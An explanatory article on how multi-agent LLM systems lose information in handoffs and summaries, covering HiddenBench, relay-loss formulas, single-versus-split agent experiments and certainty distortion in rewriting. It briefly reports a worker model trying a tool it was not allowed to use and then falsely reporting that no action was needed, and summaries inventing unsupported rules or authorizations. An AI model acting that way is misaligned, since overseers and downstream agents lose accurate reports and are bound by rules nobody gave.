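The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which can still be reached by road. But an agent given only the fact that a truck was heading for the tunnel has no reason to avoid the tunnel, and may not recognize that the truck is worth mentioning.

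Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had no discussion. They didn't tell the agents that others had different information.

Across 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 versions, agents that had the facts split among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% with split facts, 31 points below its score with full information.

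The design comes from social psychology, where such a problem is called a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In 18 groups, every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each student read only two of A's eight good points but all four bad ones. The four students together still had the complete profile, yet only 18% of these groups chose A. All the students had been warned that the others might have different information.

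Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one. In a later experiment, reported in *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of a group's decision.

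Li and colleagues also ran three of their tasks with people. When the facts were split among participants, they were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it. Participants who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had all the facts. The model was better than people at solving the problem with full information, but worse at pooling the facts when they were split.

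### Which requirement fails in a discussion

In HiddenBench, each agent could have stated its fact in a sentence, so sufficiency isn't the obstacle. To test whether the agents failed to select the right facts to share or failed to use them, Li and colleagues took 18 tasks and made every agent disclose everything in its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could use the facts once they had them, so they had mostly failed to select what to share.

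In tests on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy to only 36.7%, and asking them to share all of it raised accuracy to only 46.7%. GPT-4.1 did much better with a more specific procedure, scoring 80.0% on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted.

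Changing the instructions raised the scores so much that the low scores seem to reflect the agents' default behavior more than a fixed limit. The ordinary discussion prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably discouraged them from listing everything they knew.

Newer models have the same default. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% after a discussion in fixed turns and 95.4% with full information. They then added a controller that chooses each next step in the discussion. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, or supply an unmentioned fact, and it can call on an agent that has contributed little. When the controller used simple rules to choose among these moves, accuracy averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for fixed turns and about 70% for a single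 context with all the facts. Removing the move that calls on quiet agents reduced accuracy the most.

In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) examined what agents wrote in HiddenBench discussions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, private facts appeared in full in 1.7% of cases. This check matched text, so it could miss paraphrases, but the decisions also suggest that agents failed to pass on much of their private information. A separate call that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes and 89.7% when it had all the facts.

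In every HiddenBench task, the shared facts point to the wrong option and the private facts point to the right one. Imel and colleagues show that the benchmark therefore can't support a rule that workers should report whatever only they know. They wrote 60 new decisions in which facts pointing to either the right or the wrong option could be widely known or private. On these decisions, keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned was no better than keeping facts at random (64.0% against 64.5% with a small Qwen model).

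Keeping the facts that bear on the stated criteria did better on average, at 72.6%, but it can still mislead. One decision concerns a supplier of hospital scanners that passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, so a memory that keeps only the safety record is accurate and on topic but misleading. In Imel and colleagues' data, the balance of the surviving facts predicted a correct decision. A worker given only one side of the comparison cannot judge that balance.

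Final-answer scores probably understate how much information is lost. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, split entirely reliable facts among agents and measured whether the group answered correctly and how much of the full picture it could reconstruct. In two settings, splitting the facts reduced correct answers by 7% and 12%, but reduced the reconstruction score by 34% in both. A group can often answer the current question without the missing facts, and the loss becomes apparent only when a later question needs them.

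### The clinic again

As with the two connector types, what matters is whether the patients' age and the participants' age match. A confidence rating from the relapse worker would not show whether they do. The worker could correctly rate its finding "moderate", but a trial of the same size and result in people over 75 would get the same rating.

So the worker has to select the age range and include it in the relapse report. But its instruction doesn't single out age, and the trial will also describe the participants' other illnesses, earlier treatments, doses and length of follow-up, any of which could rule the trial out for a particular clinic. In the lookup task, the agent with the error code could at least identify the code as what it needed to look up. The lead call has the patients' age but has no indication that it plays the same role.

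The lookup task suggests sending information to the worker first. A description of the clinic's patients takes a few lines, while the trial and everything else the worker reads may run to forty pages. Giving the worker the whole description, including details that seem irrelevant, takes much less text than having the worker forward everything that might matter.

If nobody thinks to send the patients' ages, the lead call can still use a question from HiddenBench's structured discussion that doesn't require knowing what is missing. It can ask the relapse worker for one reason why the worker's finding might not hold for some patients. The worker could then name the trial's age limit without knowing how old the clinic's patients are.

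## When a short report costs more than it saves

If the relapse worker passes on everything that might matter, the lead call has to read the same forty pages the worker read. A short report avoids this but may leave out a line that matters. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) express this trade-off as a formula and test it with three models on five kinds of task.

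### When workers pass on everything

Suppose a single agent's run is cut into three stretches, each given to a separate worker. The first worker gets the whole task, works up to the first cut, and passes its entire context to the second worker as its report. The second worker runs the same model on the same text, so it continues just as the single agent would have. The third worker does the same and reaches the single agent's answer. Yu and colleagues prove by induction that this works for any number of cuts. They conclude that when a divided system does better or worse than a single agent, the cause is what its reports leave out.

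That conclusion also requires that the systems being compared use the same subquestions. In the proof, the first worker receives the whole task and the others receive no instructions of their own. A real lead call also rewrites the question into subquestions, and it can do that badly even if every worker then passes on everything. If the subquestions differ, the comparison can't separate the effect of how they were written from the effect of what the workers left out.

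A report also cannot contain more information about the next task than the record it came from. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short proof. Someone who has the record can write a report in the same way, apply the best possible rule for answering from the report alone, and be wrong exactly as often as someone who has only the report. They may also find a better rule that uses the rest of the record. So the lowest achievable error rate with the record is never higher than with the report. Information theorists call the underlying result the *data processing inequality*.

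The proof applies to an ideal reader, but a real model may overlook an age limit on page 31 of a trial and notice the same limit in a two-sentence report. A worker's reasoning can also be valuable even though it adds no information in this sense. An ideal reader could work out the prime factors of a 200-digit number from the number itself, but a real reader who needs them would much rather be given them.

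### The gain formula

Let *M* be a worker's record and *m* its report. Let *X* be the next worker's instruction, along with anything it can observe at the start, and let *Y* be the correct result of the next worker's task. Yu and colleagues define *relay information loss* as

Δ = *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*) − *I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*).

The first term measures how much the record reveals about the correct result to someone who already has the next instruction, and the second measures how much the report reveals to that person. Δ is zero if the report is sufficient and positive if it omits something the next worker needs. Δ is the same kind of quantity as Chu and Shen's reporting loss, with the worker's record in place of the agents' private observations.

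To weigh this loss against the benefit of a shorter text, Yu and colleagues use the *information bottleneck*, a method from 1999 for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a particular purpose. It gives each report a score, *I*(*M*; *m*) − β*I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*), where lower is better. A report scores badly for every bit of the record it keeps and well for every bit it reveals about the correct result. Passing on the whole record scores *H*(*M*) − β*I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*). Subtracting the report's score from the record's gives the gain from sending the report instead:

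*G* = *H*(*M* | *m*) − βΔ.

*H*(*M* | *m*) is the part of the record that nobody could reconstruct from the report, so it is roughly the amount of reading that the report saves. β is how much losing a relevant bit matters compared with saving a bit of reading. Yu and colleagues interpret it as the ability of the model that reads the report. A strong model can find what it needs in a long context, so it gains little from a shorter one and loses more when something is missing. The same report could therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

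One difficulty with the formula is that β would have to be around 100,000 before it advised against the relapse report. English text carries about one bit per letter, so forty pages hold roughly 100,000 bits, and the report leaves out nearly all of them. Whether the trial applies to the clinic's patients is a yes-or-no question, so the report can lose at most one bit about it. In general, the relevant information that a report loses is part of the text it omits, so Δ can never exceed *H*(*M* | *m*), and the formula never favors the full record when β is 1 or below.

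Almost everything therefore depends on β, which Yu and colleagues describe as a qualitative parameter and don't measure. *G* is also measured in bits rather than correct answers, so the formula can suggest which way results should move as models get stronger, but not how far.

### Three designs on five tasks

Yu and colleagues compared three designs, all with the same maximum number of steps:

- **A free single agent**, which receives the task and works on it as it likes in one context.
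- **A single agent with the same plan**, which follows the workers' sequence of subtasks but keeps everything in one context.
- **Split workers**, each of which sees only its own instruction and the report passed to it.

The difference between the last two is the effect of replacing the record with a report. The models, from weakest to strongest, were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one worker finds an object and another does the chore, so the report only has to give a location, such as egg 2 on countertop 1. In WideSearch, the task is to build a table of facts from the web. Three workers research separate parts, and the system joins them. In WebShop, one worker lists candidate products and another chooses which to buy. In WorkBench, one worker looks things up in office software and another makes the changes. TravelPlanner has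 separate workers for transport, accommodation, food and attractions, and it scores each itinerary on common sense and on hard constraints such as the total budget.

Yu and colleagues used the structure of each task to judge whether a short report could be enough. The table shows how many percentage points the split workers were ahead or behind for the weakest, middle and strongest model, in that order.

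| Task | Short report expected to be enough? | Split workers against the same plan | Split workers against the free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, with worked examples in the prompt | Yes | +19.4, +15.7, +2.3 | 0.0, −1.5, −6.0 |
| WideSearch, individual table cells (Item F1) | Yes | +7.9, +6.3, +2.8 | +11.4, +14.1, +2.6 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Yes | +1.1, +18.3, +2.8 | +1.1, +10.0, +4.4 |
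| WebShop | No | +8.0, +8.6, −0.3 | +5.0, −5.0, +0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | No | +1.7, +16.1, −23.3 | +1.7, +11.6, −17.7 |
| WorkBench | No | −0.5, −8.6, −1.4 | −3.4, −6.2, −3.4 |

Compared with using the same plan without splitting, the results fit the prediction fairly well. Splitting helped all three models on the tasks where Yu and colleagues expected a short report to be enough, and the strongest model gained less than GPT-4o-mini on each of them. On the other tasks, splitting either hurt all three models or stopped helping once the model was strong enough. The largest reversal was on TravelPlanner, where the strongest model met the hard constraints on 48.9% of trips without splitting and 25.6% with it.

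One WorkBench case shows how a report can make a mistake permanent. The task was to check whether visits to a website had exceeded 10 on any day and, if so, to create a to-do item due "next Friday". The date was Thursday, November 30, and the benchmark's answer key gave the due date as December 8. In the split system, the strongest model's reading worker took the phrase to mean the next day and reported December 1. Its report form had a field for the due date but none for the original phrase, and the writing worker had instructions to trust the form. In the single context with the same plan, the model still had the phrase when it created the item, and it used December 8.

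GPT-4o-mini failed the same case differently. Its reading worker found the right date but tried to create the item itself, with a tool it wasn't allowed to use. After the refusal, it reported that no action was needed, and the writing worker did nothing.

### How far the results support the formula

The plan itself often lowered the completion rate. On ALFWorld with worked examples, the weakest model completed 67.9% of the chores as a free agent, 48.5% with the plan in a single context, and 67.9% when split, so splitting only reversed the drop caused by the plan. The strongest model completed 99.3% as a free agent and 93.3% when split. Without worked examples, the strongest model did about as well either way (90.3% as a free agent and 89.5% when split), but splitting raised the weakest model's rate from 36.6% to 54.5%. The last column of the table is therefore the relevant one for a developer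 choosing between a free agent and a split system.

WideSearch is the best evidence for splitting in that column, because the split workers beat the free agent with every model. But its workers don't send each other reports, and no final call rewrites their findings. The result therefore supports giving independent parts separate contexts, but it doesn't test what happens when a worker has to shorten its findings. When Yu and colleagues counted complete rows instead of individual cells, the free agent scored slightly higher than the split workers with the strongest model (34.5 against 33.8).

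The large loss on TravelPlanner may not come entirely from the reports. Working from the same plan, the strongest model kept one trip from Oakland to Tucson within its $1,400 budget when the task wasn't split, but planned a trip costing $1,599 when it was. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reports. However, they had withheld the budget from all the workers, so no worker's record contained it and no report could have passed it on. Δ compares a report with the record of the worker that wrote it, so by the paper's definition this loss isn't part of Δ. It is closer to the clinic's problem, where the lead call left the patients' ages out of the relapse worker's instruction.

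Some of the differences are also tiny. Splitting did worse on WorkBench with all three models, but the gap was only one task out of 210 for one model and three for another. The gains on ALFWorld may shrink partly because a model that already completes 91% of the chores has little room to improve.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of lost information more directly by removing needed details from the reports. Without the objects' locations and states, ALFWorld success fell by 1.5, 1.5 and 5.2 points, or two, two and seven chores out of 134. The drops were probably small because the second worker could look for the objects itself. On WebShop, GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8 points when reports kept only product names, while the stronger Qwen model lost 1.0, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts for a stronger reader.

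The experiments support a modest version of the account, in which omitting needed details usually hurts and separate contexts help more when the parts are independent. They don't establish that β rises with a model's ability, because nobody estimated β separately from the results it is meant to explain.

### Small models that summarize for larger ones

Many systems have a small model summarize long documents for a larger one. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the benefits of upgrading each model. On questions about synthetic patient records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter summarizer with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same Qwen family raised accuracy by a relative 60%. Increasing the size of the model that reads the summaries from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12% on those questions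 and at most 1% on financial filings.

The larger summarizers also wrote summaries up to 4.6 times shorter than those of the smallest models, which nearly offset the extra computation needed to run them. Moving from the 1.5-billion to the 7-billion Qwen model added only 1.3% to the computation per summary. With a good enough summarizer, the system scored 4 points higher on the patient records than GPT-4o without one, so a summary can sometimes be easier to use than its source.

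One reason the summarizer matters so much is the data processing inequality, which implies that a better reader can't recover what the summary left out. But the summarizer upgrade started from a size at which models often misread a document, while the reader upgrade started from 70 billion parameters. He and colleagues found that gains from a larger reader level off somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so a system with a very weak reader might benefit more from replacing the reader first.

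He and colleagues also wanted to measure the quality of a summary without running the whole system. They took *N* documents, generated summaries of each, and had a language model calculate how probable each summary was given each document. Their estimate of the information that a summary carries about its source is

average of log₂ [ *p*(summary | its own document) ÷ mean of *p*(summary | document) over all *N* documents ].

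If a summary is equally probable whichever document it came from, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. If it could only have come from its own document, the ratio is *N* and the estimate reaches its maximum of log₂ *N*, which is 4 bits for 16 documents. He and colleagues condition all of these probabilities on the question the summary is meant to help answer. Systems with more information per token tended to perform better. The correlation between information per token and *perplexity*, a measure of a model's prediction error, was −0.84.

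This estimate can miss the loss of a qualification. Suppose that 16 trials study 16 different drugs. The sentence "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points" could only have come from one of them, so it scores the full 4 bits even though it omits the participants' ages. The estimate measures whether a summary identifies its document among the others, and a summary can do that without being sufficient. He and colleagues saw scores reach the maximum, mainly when the documents in a collection were very different. A collection of drug B trials that differed only in the participants' ages would be a much harder test.

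When they examined the summarizers' errors, they found three kinds in similar proportions:

| Error in the summary | Share of summarizer errors |
|---|---|
| It contained a wrong answer | 36.3% |
| It contained no answer | 33.3% |
| It left out details needed for the answer | 30.4% |

These are shares of the errors, not of all summaries. A reader can notice that an answer is missing and ask for the source, but is much less likely to notice a wrong answer or a missing detail, which together made up two-thirds of the errors. The summarizers also had an advantage over the clinic's relapse worker, because they were given the actual question while summarizing.

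### Comparisons at equal budgets

Dividing a task usually uses more tokens, which makes comparisons such as Anthropic's 90.2% result hard to interpret. Tran and Kiela, at Stanford, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on *thinking tokens*, which a model generates while reasoning toward an answer. The questions required linking several facts, and the models worked without tools. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across four models and two sets of questions.

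| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain of workers | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Pick the best of several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason. The teams' lead at that limit comes largely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Tran and Kiela found that limits on Gemini's thinking were unreliable, since several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call under the same nominal limit. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average and usually used fewer tokens than the teams. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8% at the largest limit.

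At 10,000 tokens, the teams that had caught up with the single agent were those in which several calls each worked on the whole question. The two designs that divided the question into subtasks were still about 3 to 4 points behind. This fits the idea that dividing the question reduced accuracy more than using several calls did. The teams also lost some correct results in handoffs and final answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right, and in 23 of them the right answer had appeared in the chain's reasoning.

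Tran and Kiela then corrupted the input to see when a team would do better, using a Qwen model and the harder questions. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the chain of workers did. Deleting tokens never gave the chain a clear lead, and neither did adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The second result is surprising because keeping out irrelevant text is the usual argument for separate contexts. Tran and Kiela suggest that working in steps helps a model separate usable text from misleading text. If both systems received the same corrupted input, as the description implies, the chain had no extra information and must have made better use of the input.

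The structure of the task can matter far more than these few points. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments with equal token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can study sales, costs and market data separately, a coordinated team did 80.9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse, because each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. As a rule of thumb, the researchers concluded that a team is rarely worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

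That rule doesn't fit a later test by the AI company Cohere. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, Cohere had agents rebuild 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests, and a team passed 61.8%. More detailed instructions narrowed the gap, with the single agent passing 57.7% and the team 63.1%. But the teams cost four to seven times as much, and their agents shared a workspace, so the lead agent could look at files that a report had left out.

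Cohere got as good a result by delegating only the research and planning, at about half the cost of delegating every stage. Each worker explored a different part of the program, and the lead then wrote the code itself with all their findings in its context. Replacing the workers with the much cheaper Luna model lowered the score from 63.6% to 60.5%, but kept about half of the team's advantage for 14% of its extra cost. The trade-off resembles the one between small and large summarizers, although the cheaper workers were clearly still useful here.

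Training could also leave stronger models with less to lose from splitting than Yu and colleagues' results suggest. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. A model that learns from such training what another agent needs would write reports with a lower Δ.

### Anthropic's advice of October 2026

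Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised business customers to consider folding subagents back into the main agent. Many companies had given each team its own subagent, so the system mirrored the organization chart. Across several customers' systems, Anthropic found that a single agent with *skills* often produced better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and often did so faster and at lower cost. Skills are sets of instructions that the agent loads in full only when it needs them; until then, it sees only short descriptions of them.

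Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context is too full, when tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that aren't needed afterwards, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

In *エージェントの構築* (2026), the article's Japanese edition, Anthropic gives its reasons. An agent that has seen the results of every earlier step can connect them better than it could from a series of summaries. Skills keep the context small without dividing the work, which removes a main reason for using subagents. Models have also become more capable since Claude Opus 4.5. Details often get lost when agents exchange information, and each exchange adds delay. One customer's single-agent system ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent version.

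Anthropic had made a similar argument for shopping agents in September. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) reports that the customer's cart, budget, preferences and order status all belong to one conversation, so dividing the work means handing them over repeatedly. The split workers in TravelPlanner were also missing a budget that every step has to respect.

The advice agrees with the controlled experiments on closely connected tasks, but it is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic doesn't name the customers or publish their scores. The older systems also had overlapping subagents and contradictory rules from different teams, so some of the improvement may come from cleaning up the instructions. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that the article also promotes Anthropic's migration tools.

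In Cornelißen's summary of the recommended procedure, a company first collects about ten test tasks with known good results. It then merges, one at a time, the subagents that wait for each other's results or use the same data, and checks after each merger which individual tasks now fail. Where subagents remain, the company divides the work by what each part needs to know, not by subject area. Anthropic also advises running every test more than once, because in one example a new failure appeared in only one of two runs.

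Merging separate calls into one can create new errors. In one customer-support example, the merged version was faster, but it answered a question about a delivery date by itself, whereas the earlier system would have had the shipping specialist look up the date.

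## How a single rewriting drops qualifications

The relapse worker reduced forty pages to "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points." Most of what it left out was unnecessary, but it should have kept the source's "may" and the age limit of 65. Distinguishing these omissions from the harmless ones requires a more exact definition of a qualification.

### A test for qualifications

A phrase is a qualification if removing it changes what a careful reader should conclude about the question. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in model output, applies nearly the same standard to its test documents, where dropping the qualifier must materially change the meaning, as when "may acquire the company" becomes "will acquire the company".

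The relapse worker's sentence lost at least five kinds of qualifications. The last three rows of this table add invented details to the clinic's story.

| Kind | What the worker's record contained | Why it matters to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of certainty | The authors' "may", and an interval from 19 points in B's favor to 3 against | B might be no better than A |
| Population and conditions | Every participant was under 65 | The result might not hold for patients over 75 |
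| Conflicting evidence | A smaller trial found no difference | The true effect is probably below 8 points |
| Support status | The worker took the figure from the abstract and never checked it against the results | The figure might be wrong |
| How far the search went | The worker searched one database and stopped after two trials | Better trials might exist |

A reader can see that the first three are missing by comparing the sentence with the two trials. The last two concern what the worker did and appear in neither trial, so a reader could find them only in the record of its searches. *Gavel* (2026) makes similar distinctions in a checklist for grading evidence summaries, which has separate items for the level of certainty, the reasons for lowering it, the search strategy and the gaps in the evidence.

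Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often summaries contain permissions or requirements that nothing in the record supports. The summaries came from agents compacting their contexts while working on artificial tasks. With two open models, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an unsupported restriction, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported authorization. Most of the restrictions Chu traced followed the agent's own earlier reasoning that an action needed approval, which the summary then presented as a rule. The rates are low, but an agent that continues from such a summary has no way to tell whether a rule was actually given or began as a guess.

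### Two hard cases

A count of lost hedge words will exaggerate the damage, because some hedges are routine. If the trial report had ended with "these results may interest prescribers", removing "may" would change nothing for the clinic. Speech is full of such hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which had models shorten the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, found that the shortening mostly removed conversational hedges and added a smaller number of formal ones.

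Even the "may" that does matter is partly redundant, because the confidence interval shows the same doubt more precisely. The worker could safely drop the word if it kept the interval. But it has to apply the test to the report as a whole, because if it judged each phrase separately, it might drop both, each because the other was there.

The other hard case is a condition that doesn't matter to the subquestion but could decide what the clinic does. Suppose everyone who took B in the trial had a blood test every month. The tests presumably had no effect on relapse, so the relapse worker can answer its question without mentioning them. But the cost worker has priced only the drug, and with twelve blood tests a year B may be more than the clinic can afford. By the test above, the blood tests are a qualification of the clinic's decision but not of the relapse finding, and a worker in an isolated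 context can apply that test only to the question it was given.

The experiments below don't cover this case. They compare a text with its source, which can show that a model changed something, but not whether the change mattered for someone else's question.

### Certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite sentences and measured how often the new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. They call the share that changed in either direction *certainty distortion*.

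Older classifiers that score one text at a time tended to miss small differences, so Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs. GPT-5.4 mini received the original and the rewriting as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which was which, and chose among five answers ranging from clearly A to clearly B. It then judged the pair again with the order reversed. Belem and colleagues used the milder verdict if both favored the same text and recorded a tie if they favored different texts.

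To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people rate a total of 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to how readers perceive certainty overall, but any single rating it gives is unreliable.

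The material was 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, at least half of which contained an expression of uncertainty. The models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them for *The New York Times*, and they paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewritings that changed the certainty and the ratio of increases to decreases.

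| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
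| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models added certainty more often than they removed it. Some of this is inevitable with hedged sentences, which have more room to gain certainty than to lose it. But on the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain texts and lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones.

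Each model also paraphrased its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came at the first rewriting. X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain with further rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewriting and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly flat. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many uncertain expressions per hundred words as the findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that more of these expressions may therefore have been left to lose after the first rewriting, but they did not test this.

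Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7% of the news rewritings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 did raise certainty less often than nano, in 15.1% of cases compared with 23.2%. On the X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

These numbers probably overstate how often a rewriting loses a qualification. In one case, a finding that a strong social media presence "may be" more important to a fashion model than a top agency became a finding that it "can matter more". The judge marked this as a substantial increase in certainty, but few readers would act differently. In another case, which also counts as one distortion, a radiologist had listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone.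 Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease, which could lead a doctor to start treating the patient for it.

Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite and summarize whole documents, which is closer to a worker's job. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims they kept, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For whole X-ray reports, the rate of change was 2 to 5%. The researchers have not checked this version of the judge against people in the same way.

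*Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports much worse results for medical text. It tracks 9,184 statements, each labeled by how certain it is, in 1,200 clinical documents. When three models summarized or revised the documents, each preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time, and about two in five of the statements they kept became definite. The models omitted some findings altogether. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Belem and colleagues averaged over every matched sentence, and most sentences in a report may express no doubt to begin with.

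Why models do this is still unclear. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model agrees with a claim and whether it strengthens that claim. Journalistic style could explain some of the news results, though the published news versions of the same findings differed in certainty only 23.9% of the time. Training on human preferences may also contribute, because earlier studies found that raters tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty.

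### Summaries that go beyond the study

A sentence can keep its "may" and still lose the age limit. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at this kind of loss. They classed a text as *generalized* if any of its conclusions did one of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective";
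- reported a result in the present tense;
- recommended an action.

Otherwise the text was *restricted*. A model overgeneralized when it wrote a generalized summary of a restricted source. Peters and Chin-Yee asked only whether the summary went further than the source, not whether the scientists' own generalizations were justified.

The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The next table shows how many of the summaries had one when the model was given a plain request and when it was told not to introduce inaccuracies.

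| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that got the request except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. The request may instead have produced longer summaries, which would have more chances to include a generalized sentence, and one such sentence was enough for a summary to count as generalized.

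More specific instructions seem to help, but only partly. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of rewritings that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

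Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, these experts write for other doctors, and summaries from a university press office might have been more general.

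One article concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. This version omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

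But the coding tracks grammar, which isn't quite the same as scope. It correctly counts "Drug B cuts relapse" as generalized, but it counts "Relapse was lower in patients who took B" as restricted, although that sentence also omits the patients' ages. It can also flag a summary that keeps the population. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity, and this counted as an overgeneralization because the original had "was".

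Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word increased the distortion of certainty. The two studies used different models and measured the loss of different qualifications, so neither supports a general rule about temperature.

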